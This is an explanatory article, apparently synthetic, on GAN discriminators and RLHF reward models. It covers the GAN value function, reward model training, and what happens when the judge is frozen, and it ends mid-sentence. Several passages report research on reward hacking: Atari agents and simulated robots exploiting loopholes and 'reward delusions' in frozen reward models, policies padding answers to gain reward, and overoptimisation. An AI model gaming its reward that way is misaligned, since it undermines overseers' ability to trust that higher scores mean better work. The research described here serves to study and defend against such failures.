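# Learned Judges That Retrain Against What They Judge: GAN Discriminators and Refreshed Reward Models

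## What are a discriminator and a reward model, and how is each trained?

No formula can score many of the qualities people want in a machine-learning model's output, such as realism in a photograph or helpfulness in an answer. Engineers instead train a second model as a judge, then train the first model to raise the judge's score. Every learned judge makes errors, and the first model may learn to exploit them before it learns to produce better output. One remedy is to retrain the judge on the first model's current output.

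Two well-known methods use this arrangement. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a technique first used to make images, the judge is a *discriminator*, which keeps training throughout. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for fitting chatbots to people's preferences, the judge is a *reward model*, which developers have often trained once and then left unchanged.

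### The GAN game

Goodfellow et al. (2014) trained two neural networks against each other in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The *generator*, G, turns a list of random numbers z, called noise, into a sample such as an image. Different noise gives a different image, so the generator defines a distribution of images without an explicit formula for it. The *discriminator*, D, takes an image x and outputs a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. Goodfellow et al. compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

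Neural networks learn by using derivatives to find which direction to nudge each parameter to improve a score. A person could judge the generator's images, but *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody can take the derivative of a person's judgement. Because the discriminator is itself a neural network, the derivatives can be calculated backwards from its score, through the pixels of the image, to the generator's parameters. The generator never receives a real image, so all its information about what real images look like comes through the discriminator.

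Both networks train on the same quantity, the value function, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real } x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise } z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The term $\log D(x)$, averaged over real images, is high when the discriminator gives real images scores near 1. The term $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, averaged over random noise, is high when the discriminator gives generated images scores near 0. If the discriminator gives 0.9 to every real image and 0.1 to every generated one, V is 2 log 0.9, or about −0.21, which is close to its upper limit of 0. If the discriminator cannot tell the two apart and gives 0.5 to everything, V drops to about −1.39. The generator can affect only the second term, because the first contains only the scores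 of real images.

Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a batch of noise and run it through the generator to get fake images. Draw a batch of real images of the same size.
2. Adjust the discriminator's parameters slightly so that V rises. Do this k times, with fresh batches each time.
3. Draw new noise, hold the discriminator still, and adjust the generator's parameters slightly so that V falls. Then go back to the start.

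Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the setting that takes the least computation. They argued that training the discriminator to completion before each generator update would take too much computation and, with a finite set of real images, lead to overfitting. Alternating the updates instead keeps the discriminator close to its best response, provided the generator changes slowly enough. At that best response, an image's score depends only on how common the image is among real images compared with generated ones. This pattern, in which the judge and the model it judges take turns training against each other's latest version, is called *co-adaptation*.

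Early in training, the fakes are poor and the discriminator confidently rejects them, which makes the generator's term almost flat. Suppose a fake scores 0.01 and the discriminator ends in a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The slope of $\log(1 - D)$ with respect to the sigmoid's input then has a size of only 0.01, so the generator learns very little. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. Its slope at the same point is 0.99, about a hundred times steeper, and the game still has the same equilibrium.

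### RLHF in three steps

A GAN needs examples of good output. For some tasks none exist, because people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot produce it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked on such tasks, including getting a simulated robot to do a backflip. Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person score everything the robot did was impractical. Instead, they showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a model to predict the answers. The model's predictions then served as the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and novel behaviours like the backflip took about an hour of human time.

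*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language models that summarise Reddit posts, using three steps that later work has largely kept.

**Collecting preferences.** The process starts from a language model already trained on human-written examples, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. For each post, Stiennon and colleagues gathered summaries from several sources, including the current model, the starting model and the post's own author, and paid labellers to pick the better of two. They collected about 64,800 comparisons. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same method for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. They sped up the labelling by having people rank four to nine responses at once, since a ranking of nine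 yields 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model learns from labels that other labellers would sometimes dispute.

**Training the reward model.** The reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and puts out a single number r(x, y). Nobody ever tells it what the number should be; the data only record which response won. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

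$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(x, y_l) - r(x, y_w)\big)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that won, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and σ is the sigmoid. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

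Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all the comparisons. If the reward model scores the winner three points above the loser, the loss on that pair is about 0.05 and the parameters hardly change. The loss rises to about 3.05 if the winner is three points below, and the parameters change much more.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Both OpenAI teams shifted the scale so that human-written examples averaged zero. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses, and the reward model's training data covers only the kinds of response that labellers compared.

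**Optimising the policy.** The *policy* is the model under training, here the language model. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. A GAN can pass derivatives from the judge straight into the generator, but picking one word out of a vocabulary has no derivative, which is why language models need reinforcement learning at this point. The policy does not train on the raw score. Stiennon and colleagues used

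$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to response y, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a fixed copy of the starting model. If the policy has made a response a hundred times likelier than it was at the start, the logarithm is 4.6 and the response loses 4.6β from its reward. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the starting model, which researchers measure in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Hence the name *KL penalty*. The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy must gain to pay for each nat of movement. The objective in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) has the same shape, so the recipe has aged well.

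Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy close to the sort of text the reward model saw in training, where the model's scores are more reliable. The penalty also limits how much reward the policy earns. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) found that a policy with more freedom to move from its starting point earned higher reward but wrote less natural text.

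It is less clear how much protection the penalty gives. One way to check is to replace the human labellers with a fixed, trusted reward model. Its score is the *gold reward*, and the score of the reward model trained on its labels is the *proxy reward*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used this set-up and found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point, but brought no measurable gain in gold reward at that distance. This suggests that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does little to increase the gold reward it gains along the way.

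Training against an imperfect judge can still improve output substantially, at least up to a point. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Developers can also repeat the whole cycle, collecting new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retraining the reward model. This is a *refresh*. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain the argument for it in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*: optimisation moves the policy away from its starting point, so a reward model from the first round ends up scoring text unlike anything in its training data. Christiano and colleagues used refreshes from the beginning, training their reward predictor and policy at the same time, and reported that feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Stiennon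 and colleagues switched to collecting labels in large batches and retraining in between, mainly to get better labels. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the cycle could run continuously, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning. So the early version of RLHF was in this respect closer to a GAN than the language-model versions that followed.

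### How the parts line up

| | GAN | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Model under training | Generator | Policy |
| Its input | Random noise | A prompt |
| Judge | Discriminator | Reward model |
| Where the judge's knowledge comes from | Real data | Human preference labels |
| Meaning of the judge's score | Probability that a sample is real | A number whose gaps predict preferences |
| How the score reaches the model | Derivatives through the judge | A reward for reinforcement learning |
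| When the judge retrains | Every round | Often never, sometimes in batches |

Pfau and Vinyals (2016) stated the link early and precisely in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*. Actor-critic methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that train a policy (the actor) together with a second model (the critic) that predicts how much reward the policy's actions will bring. Pfau and Vinyals described an environment in which the actor sets every pixel of an image. The environment then randomly shows either that image or a real one, and gives a reward of 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's. A critic that predicts this reward does a discriminator's job. With a few adjustments, such as hiding the real images from the actor, the set-up becomes a GAN.

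The actor's images can't affect the random pick, so they can't raise the true reward. The critic isn't given this information. It learns that certain features go along with reward, and the actor adds those features to its images. The features then no longer predict reward, so the next update lowers the critic's estimate for them. Pfau and Vinyals attributed the adversarial relationship between the two networks in a GAN to this setup, since an actor and a critic normally have complementary goals.

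RLHF lacks that peculiarity. Better responses win more comparisons, so a refreshed reward model has no built-in tendency to lower the policy's scores. It lowers the score of a trick only if labellers dislike the trick. A discriminator is stricter because it enforces resemblance to the real data, lowering its score for anything that sets generated samples apart, including harmless quirks and even improvements.

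Some methods use a discriminator as a reward model. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) covers, a discriminator compares a learner's actions with an expert's, and its score becomes the learner's reward. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) did something similar with text, putting a discriminator in the reward model's place inside ordinary reinforcement learning software. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss, always counting the answer from a stronger "teacher" model as the winner. This is how a reward model is trained, except that the labels mark which answer came from the teacher instead of which one people preferred.

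The analogy can also run the other way. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats repeated RLHF as a game in which one player fits a reward model to all the human data so far and an adversary trains a policy to maximise the reward model's score. This framing leaves open whether the reward model keeps up with the policy in practice.

### Three terms for what goes wrong

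*Exploitation* means raising the judge's score through its errors, without producing better output. *Overoptimisation* begins when true quality starts to fall while the judge's score keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it similarly, as a regime in which more proxy reward comes with less true reward. *Mode collapse* means that the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample found in the *reference data*, the examples of good output that the judge compares against.

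Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved summaries, then looked at the cases where the improved version was shorter. Human evaluators preferred the shorter, better summary 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, so a policy could gain some reward by padding. They also saw overoptimisation when they pushed policies hard against an early reward model, whose scores ended up negatively correlated with human preferences. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of mode collapse in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", in which a generator trained too long without a discriminator update maps many different noise inputs to the same image.

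Exploitation and mode collapse are different failures, and a model can have either without the other. A generator that should draw all ten handwritten digits but draws only flawless 1s has collapsed, even though any one of its images could pass for real. A policy that pads every answer with different filler is exploiting its judge, but its answers still vary. A careful reader can notice the padding in a single answer, but noticing the missing digits requires looking at a whole batch.

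## What does a generator do to a discriminator that has stopped learning?

If an engineer stops updating the discriminator partway through GAN training but keeps training the generator, the generator still receives gradients that point towards higher scores. The images it ends up making depend on which ones the frozen discriminator happens to score highest.

### Why one image is enough

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) noted in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that the best generator against any fixed discriminator is a delta function. It puts all its probability on the single input that the discriminator rates most likely to be real.

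The generator's updates lower the average of $\log(1 - D)$ over the images it makes, and each image's contribution depends only on its own score. The highest-scoring image contributes the lowest value, so a generator that makes only that image reaches the lowest possible average. Giving any probability to a lower-scoring image raises the average. The alternative objective that Goodfellow and colleagues suggested, raising $\log D(G(z))$, has the same result because it also depends only on each image's score.

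Barnett (2018) wrote out the full proof in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* after noticing that several earlier papers had claimed the result without proving it. He assumed that the discriminator's score changes continuously with the image and that the set of possible images is closed and bounded. The second assumption is reasonable for pictures, since every pixel's brightness lies between a minimum and a maximum. Together, the assumptions guarantee that some image has the highest score. If several images tie, the generator can split its output among them, but it gains nothing by doing so.

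The calculation doesn't account for variety. A thousand copies of the top-scoring image have a higher average score than a thousand different, excellent images that each score slightly less.

Ordinary GAN training has a milder form of the same problem. Each generator update holds the discriminator fixed, so Metz and colleagues described it as a partial collapse towards a single point. The damage depends on how far the generator gets before the discriminator's next update, which in turn depends on the size of the generator's steps and what its network can represent. A long gap between updates leads to the Helvetica scenario that Goodfellow and colleagues warned of.

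### An example with made-up numbers

Suppose there are only three kinds of real image, A, B and C, and the generator already makes all three in roughly the right proportions. When a discriminator has trained fully against a fixed generator, it scores each image as

$$D(x) = \frac{\text{share of } x \text{ in the real data}}{\text{share of } x \text{ in the real data} + \text{share of } x \text{ in the generator's output}}$$

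which gives these scores:

| Image | Share of real data | Share of generator's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

There is also an image X, which looks nothing like a real photograph. It has never appeared in the real data or in the generator's output, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0, and training has never corrected the discriminator's score for it. The network still outputs a number for X, as it does for any input. Suppose that number is 0.9.

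With the discriminator frozen, the generator's average of $\log(1 - D)$ starts at about −0.69. It falls to −1.56 if the generator makes half X and half A, and to its minimum of −2.30 if the generator makes only X. The generator then has its best possible score, although all of its output is unrealistic.

If we remove X and rerun the example, the generator moves entirely to A because A has the highest remaining score, 0.56, and the generator's average falls to −0.81. Every image it makes is now realistic, but B and C, which make up half of the real data, are missing.

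The generator exploits the discriminator when it moves to X, because X's score of 0.9 was a mistake. Moving to A is mode collapse, which doesn't require a mistake. A's score of 0.56 was correct when the discriminator froze, since the generator was then making too few copies of A, but it went out of date as soon as the generator started making more. A more accurate discriminator would no longer rank X first, but the generator could still abandon B and C.

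The example leaves out the difficulty of finding X. A real generator follows derivatives from wherever it currently is instead of looking through all possible images, so it may stop at an image that scores higher than its neighbours without being the best overall. That could offer some protection if high-scoring junk were rare or far from realistic images. But people who make "fooling images" by raising an image classifier's score have found such junk with little trouble, which suggests the protection may be weak.

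### The argument over face images

This property of frozen judges was at issue in a dispute in the AI safety community. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) listed what she saw as holes in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity. One of her targets was the claim that human values are fragile, so that a machine that learned all but one component of them, such as a dislike of boredom, would produce a terrible future. Grace compared values to faces. A face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but machine-learning models trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, and she included eight computer-generated faces, not hand-picked, as examples. If models learn values about as well as they learn faces, the errors may be small.

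Ordinary samples from a face generator did not persuade Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that researches AI risk. He wanted to see the image that a model rates as the most face-like possible, and he wanted it to look human.

Commenters disagreed about whether that was a fair request. One objected that image generators sample from a distribution of faces rather than maximise face-likeness. If the request was for the most probable face, the commenter said, anyone could produce it by setting a GAN's noise input to zero. The commenter posted the result from StyleGAN2-ADA, a face-generating GAN, which was an ordinary human face.

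Defenders of Soares answered that the most probable output and the highest-scoring output are different things. Someone who wants an excellent essay has no use for the most typical essay. They need something that can still recognise excellence after a search through an enormous number of candidates. On this view, a system that plans ahead to achieve high value is doing this kind of search, so the face generator is the wrong comparison.

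The other side granted that maximising a discriminator's score directly would probably produce something horrifying, but replied that people don't use image generators that way. Many newer generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps. A user can add a second model that steers this process towards a description, while the diffusion model keeps the result close to realistic images. The defenders thought this constraint would stop helping when the goal was something unusual, because staying close to familiar examples also rules out anything good but unfamiliar.

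Both sides were partly right. Drawing a sample from a finished generator involves no maximising, but the faces in Grace's post came from a GAN, whose generator is trained to raise a discriminator's score. The generator still made normal faces, so whatever prevented it from finding the discriminator's equivalent of X must have operated during training. One commenter suggested that the discriminator's continued training prevented this, and made a testable prediction that if the discriminator stops training while the generator continues, the generator will start to make strange, non-human images. The same commenter expected reinforcement learning to go wrong in a similar way when people stop supplying labels, because the reward model would then stop learning while the policy kept training.

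### Freezing the discriminator of a working GAN

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) had already run the experiment in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, more than two years before the exchange, but for a different reason. They wanted to know whether a successfully trained GAN sits at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If it does, freezing the discriminator should be harmless. The generator would find no way to improve its objective, and its images would stay at least as good as before.

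Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three standard kinds of GAN on each of two datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the celebrity faces of CelebA. Two were Wasserstein GANs, whose discriminators output an unrestricted number instead of a probability. The third was a version of the original GAN that limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change. Farnia and Ozdaglar trained each GAN for 200,000 generator updates, then fixed the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more.

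Neither prediction held for any of the six GANs. The generator's objective fell quickly as soon as the extra training against the frozen discriminators began, and Farnia and Ozdaglar reported that the images "completely lost their quality". The discriminators had already completed a full and successful training run, so the failure was not caused by freezing a weak discriminator too early. Farnia and Ozdaglar concluded that the two networks must be trained together for a GAN to behave properly.

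The face experiments are close to a direct test of the commenter's prediction, and they support it. However, they showed a loss of quality, which is a looser description than the non-human faces the commenter predicted, and the main evidence for that loss is a set of sample pictures shown beside the falling objective. The networks were also much simpler than the ones behind the faces in Grace's post, and a larger generator might take more or less time to go wrong. But the direction of the result was the same across three designs and two kinds of image.

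Farnia and Ozdaglar also explained why a good GAN need not be at an equilibrium. If the generator reproduced the real data exactly, the best discriminator would give every image the same score. Freezing that discriminator would be safe, because the generator could not raise its score by changing its images. Real generators don't match the data exactly, partly because engineers deliberately restrict them to keep training stable. The discriminator's scores therefore vary from image to image, and the generator can change its images to get higher scores.

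Their simplest theoretical case uses numbers drawn from a bell curve in place of images. The real data has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The generator's bell curve can have any average, but its standard deviation can't exceed 1. Suppose its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, so it makes too many numbers near 0 and too few further out. The best discriminator against this generator gives 0 a score of 0.33, 2 a score of 0.69 and 4 a score of 0.995. If that discriminator is then frozen, the generator can raise its average score by moving its curve away from 0. Once the curve is centred on 10, nearly every number the generator makes scores close to 1, although real data almost never falls that far from 0.

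The discriminator in this case had made no error. When it was frozen, a number near 10 really was far more likely to be real than generated, because the old generator almost never produced one. But the score was accurate only for that generator. In the made-up example, training against a frozen discriminator with no blind spots made the generator's output less varied. Here it also makes the output unrealistic, so even a perfect discriminator is unsafe to freeze unless the generator already matches the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar do not claim that this happens to every imperfect GAN, and they give a case, with a generator that is too spread out instead of too narrow, in which an equilibrium does exist.

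### Frozen rewards in reinforcement learning

A policy trained on a fixed reward model is in much the same position as a generator trained against a frozen discriminator. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of freezing the reward model in nine Atari games. Each game's own score, which the agents never saw, showed how well they were really doing.

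In the normal version of their method, an agent first learned from recordings of a person playing. It then trained for 50 million steps using the method of Christiano and colleagues, in which new comparisons of the agent's clips keep updating the reward model. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest during training. In most of the experiments the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points, so human labelling errors are unlikely to explain what followed.

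Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each of nine games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though it had a finished reward model from the first step and the original agent had only a half-trained one for much of its run.

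In the training curves for those games, the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance kept climbing while the true game score plummeted, because the agent was increasingly exploiting loopholes it had found. Ibarz and colleagues also saw this pattern in some runs with live feedback, especially with noisy labels, but those drops in score were temporary, and exploitation lasted only when the reward model was frozen.

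Six of the nine games showed no collapse, so a frozen reward model is not certain to fail. Ibarz and colleagues had chosen the other three because they are hard to explore, meaning that an agent on its own rarely finds anything worth points. This may partly explain the collapses, since a new agent in such a game has plenty of time to wander into situations that the reward model's clips never covered. The experiment wasn't designed to separate this effect from other differences between the games.

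McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) centred *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* on the frozen test. They called the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, and a new agent trained from scratch on the frozen model a relearner. Most earlier work had reported only how well the sampler performed. McKinney and colleagues argued that this can hide a bad reward model, since the model may be accurate only for the sampler's behaviour. In that case the method has learned a policy, using the reward model as a training aid, but has not really learned a reward. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward, for example with a better algorithm or a larger network.

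McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on HalfCheetah, a standard simulated robot that earns reward for running. Simulated labellers compared clips according to the true reward. The researchers varied only how much the sampler practised while the reward model was learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each amount of practice, they trained ten reward models and then five relearners on each, 50 relearners in all.

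More practice improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. To explain this, McKinney and colleagues looked at the clips used to train the reward models. With 1 million steps, the clips ranged from poor running to good. With 8 million, the sampler became skilled early, so nearly all of its clips showed good running. They suspect that the reward model then learned to make fine distinctions among good runs but learned little about how to get from bad runs to good ones. A relearner starts out moving at random, where such a reward model would give it the least guidance. This is a hypothesis, and extra practice did not have the same effect in a simpler set of environments with few possible situations.

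In one of those simpler environments, the reward errors are directly visible. The environment has two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The sampler soon learns to stay there, so the reward model sees few clips from the outside room. Its scores for the outside squares are largely guesswork, and some are higher than the score for being inside. These errors, which McKinney and colleagues called "reward delusions", correspond to X in the made-up example.

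For this test, McKinney and colleagues calculated the best policy for the frozen reward directly, allowing it a little randomness, so the relearners did not have to find the delusions by trial and error. With a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, and almost as many did substantially worse, earning true rewards near zero.

They then trained five reward networks, each on a different random resampling of the comparisons, and used the average of the five as the reward. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so evaluating only the samplers would have shown no benefit.

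Averaging works because the networks' scores mostly agree on samples like their training data and differ on samples unlike it. In the made-up example, suppose five discriminators, all trained on plenty of As, score A at about 0.56 but score X at 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The average for X is 0.46, so a frozen average now sends the generator to A instead of X. Averaging can remove an accidental high score, but it does nothing for B and C and can't correct a mistake that all five networks share.

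These reinforcement learning studies test only for exploitation. Loss of variety hardly comes up, because a robot needs only one good way to run. The studies are also small in scale. McKinney and colleagues pointed out that HalfCheetah's true reward is close to a weighted sum of a few measurements, and that fixes that work there may fail in larger systems. A language model in RLHF also starts from a better position than a relearner, because it begins as the supervised model, whose answers resemble the ones that labellers compared.

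*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a more favourable result for frozen rewards. It uses feedback to correct a flawed proxy reward. To check for the weakness that McKinney and colleagues had found, the study froze the corrected rewards and trained new policies on them from different random starting points. The new policies were close to optimal in all three simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing a patient's glucose and responding to a pandemic.

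In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the correction process had used. The study recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the correction took. A developer can follow that advice without knowing the true reward, but would need to measure it to find out how much longer the policy could safely train.

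## Why does retraining the discriminator lead to realistic samples?

Farnia and Ozdaglar's generators went wrong because they trained against a frozen discriminator, whose way of scoring samples never changed. If the discriminator retrains whenever the generator changes, its scores depend on what the generator currently produces. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the generator then does best by matching the distribution of the real data exactly.

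### The best discriminator for a given generator

The proof assumes that the discriminator has unlimited capacity, meaning that it can give any image any score without affecting its scores for other images. Hold the generator still, and write $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ for how common image x is in the real data and $p_g(x)$ for how common it is in the generator's output. The value function becomes a total over all possible images:

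$$V(D,G) = \int_x \Big[p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\Big]\,dx$$

Each image's score appears only in its own term, so the discriminator can maximise the terms one at a time. In the made-up example, image A makes up 0.5 of the real data and 0.4 of the generator's output, so its term is $0.5\log D + 0.4\log(1-D)$. The derivative, $0.5/D - 0.4/(1-D)$, is zero when D is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. The same step for any image gives

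$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

which is the formula that produced the scores in the earlier table.

Dividing $D^*(x)$ by $1 - D^*(x)$ gives $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_g(x)$. This is the *density ratio*, which measures how many times as likely an image is under the real data as under the generator. For A it is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The discriminator learns this ratio by training to classify images as real or generated, without being given the probability of any image.

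If an image appears in neither distribution, as with X, its term is zero whatever its score, so this calculation doesn't determine the score.

### Why one image is no longer the best answer

Putting the best discriminator back into the value function shows what the generator is minimising:

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_g\,\|\,m\big) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g\big)$$

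Here m is an equal mixture of the real and generated image distributions, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the KL divergences of those two distributions from m. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of log 2 when they have no images in common. The value function therefore ranges from −1.39 for a perfect copy to 0 for no overlap. A generator trained against a fully retrained discriminator is reducing the distance between its distribution and the real one, although the algorithm never calculates either distribution.

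With a frozen discriminator, the value function is a straight line in the generator's shares, because doubling an image's share doubles its contribution. A straight line is lowest at one end, so the generator does best by putting everything on a single image. Retraining always picks the discriminator that gives the highest value, so the generator instead minimizes the upper edge of a family of straight lines. That edge is shaped like a bowl, and its lowest point is where the generator's shares match the real data.

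Each generator update still holds the discriminator fixed, so it follows one of the lines. If the discriminator is at its best response, that line touches the bowl at the generator's current position and has the same slope there, at least for images the generator already makes. A small step along the line therefore moves the generator down the bowl. A long step can be harmful, because the line keeps falling after the bowl starts to rise again. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues could prove convergence only for sufficiently small updates.

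Their proof also requires the discriminator to reach its best response to the current generator before every generator step, and it lets the generator adjust the probability of each image directly. A real generator can adjust only its network's parameters, which limits the distributions it can produce and may leave it stuck. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that neural networks perform well in practice. A real discriminator also has limited capacity, which can let the generator's samples lose variety.

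The theorem requires a perfect discriminator, but real GANs train on a finite set of real images. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a discriminator with unlimited capacity, trained to completion on such a set, would give a score above zero only to those exact images and would reject a genuine photograph missing from the set. They speculated that an ordinary discriminator may work better partly because it overfits less. So the theorem explains the direction in which training pushes the generator, but it can't fully explain why real GANs work.

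### The exploit closes

Now let the discriminator in the example keep training. The generator finds X, with its mistaken score of 0.9, and moves 10% of its output there, taking a proportional amount from A, B and C. The discriminator then retrains on the new output:

| Image | Share of real data | Share of generator's output | Score before | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
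| B | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| X | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

Before the discriminator retrains, the move lowers the generator's average of $\log(1-D)$ from −0.69 to −0.85, and lower is better for the generator. After retraining, the average is −0.67, slightly worse than before the generator found X. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has risen from 0.006 to 0.042.

A now has the highest score, so the next update pushes the generator towards A. If the generator moves all of X's 10% to A, its shares of A, B and C become 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. Retraining the discriminator gives them scores of 0.52, 0.45 and 0.53, and the divergence drops to 0.002, lower than at the start. C now scores slightly higher than A, and the generator is still making too many copies of B. Further small corrections move all three scores towards 0.5.

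The correction worked because the generator had moved only part of its output. If it had moved everything to X before the discriminator retrained, the best discriminator would have given 0 to every generated image and 1 to every real one. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) notes that such a discriminator causes problems in practice because its output is constant within each group. Images at X would score badly, but the slope of the score around X would be zero, so the generator would have no indication of which way to move them.

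### What does the work

Once 10% of the generator's images are Xs, about one in ten of the generated images the discriminator trains on is an X, labelled as generated. Exploiting an error therefore produces the data that corrects it, and the more the generator relies on the error, the faster it produces that data. A rare exploit takes longer to correct. If only one generated image in 10,000 were an X, and each batch had 100 generated images, an X would appear in about one batch in a hundred.

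An older method, noise-contrastive estimation, lacks this supply of fresh examples. Its model also learns by telling real data from fakes, but the fakes always come from the same noise distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that learning slows dramatically once the model has learned even a roughly correct distribution over a few of the variables. This is probably because the noise has become too easy to recognise, whereas a GAN's fakes improve along with the generator.

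The discriminator's training labels need no human labeller and are always correct, because each one records only whether an image is real or generated. In RLHF, by contrast, labellers compare outputs and can disagree about which is better. The discriminator's labels don't measure the quality of an individual image, since a generated image that could pass for a photograph is still labelled "generated". But if images like it are equally common among the real and generated images, half of them will be labelled "real", and the discriminator's score for them will settle at 0.5.

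Retraining would be much less effective if the discriminator rated quality on a fixed scale. If image A scored highest on that scale, retraining would still lower the scores of bad images, but the generator would then settle on making only A. In a GAN, A's score falls as the generator makes more of it, reaching 0.5 when A is as common in the generator's output as in the real data. If the generator makes A more often than that, the score drops below 0.5 and training pushes the generator to make less of it. No image keeps the highest score for long, so the generator has to match the whole distribution of real data.

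### What is a finished discriminator worth?

At the ideal end point, the generator makes only realistic images, and the discriminator gives each of them a score of 0.5. The score of an unrealistic image X that the generator used to make no longer affects either network's objective, so later training can let it drift back up. Such a discriminator would be useless as a reward for training a new generator from scratch, because it gives all realistic images the same score and everything else arbitrary scores.

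The same problem occurs in generative adversarial imitation learning, where the discriminator also ends at 0.5 for every situation and action. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) calls it unsuitable as a reward for this reason. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) likewise states that a converged discriminator cannot train a policy from scratch.

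Fu and colleagues changed the discriminator so that it would leave a usable reward behind. Theirs has the form

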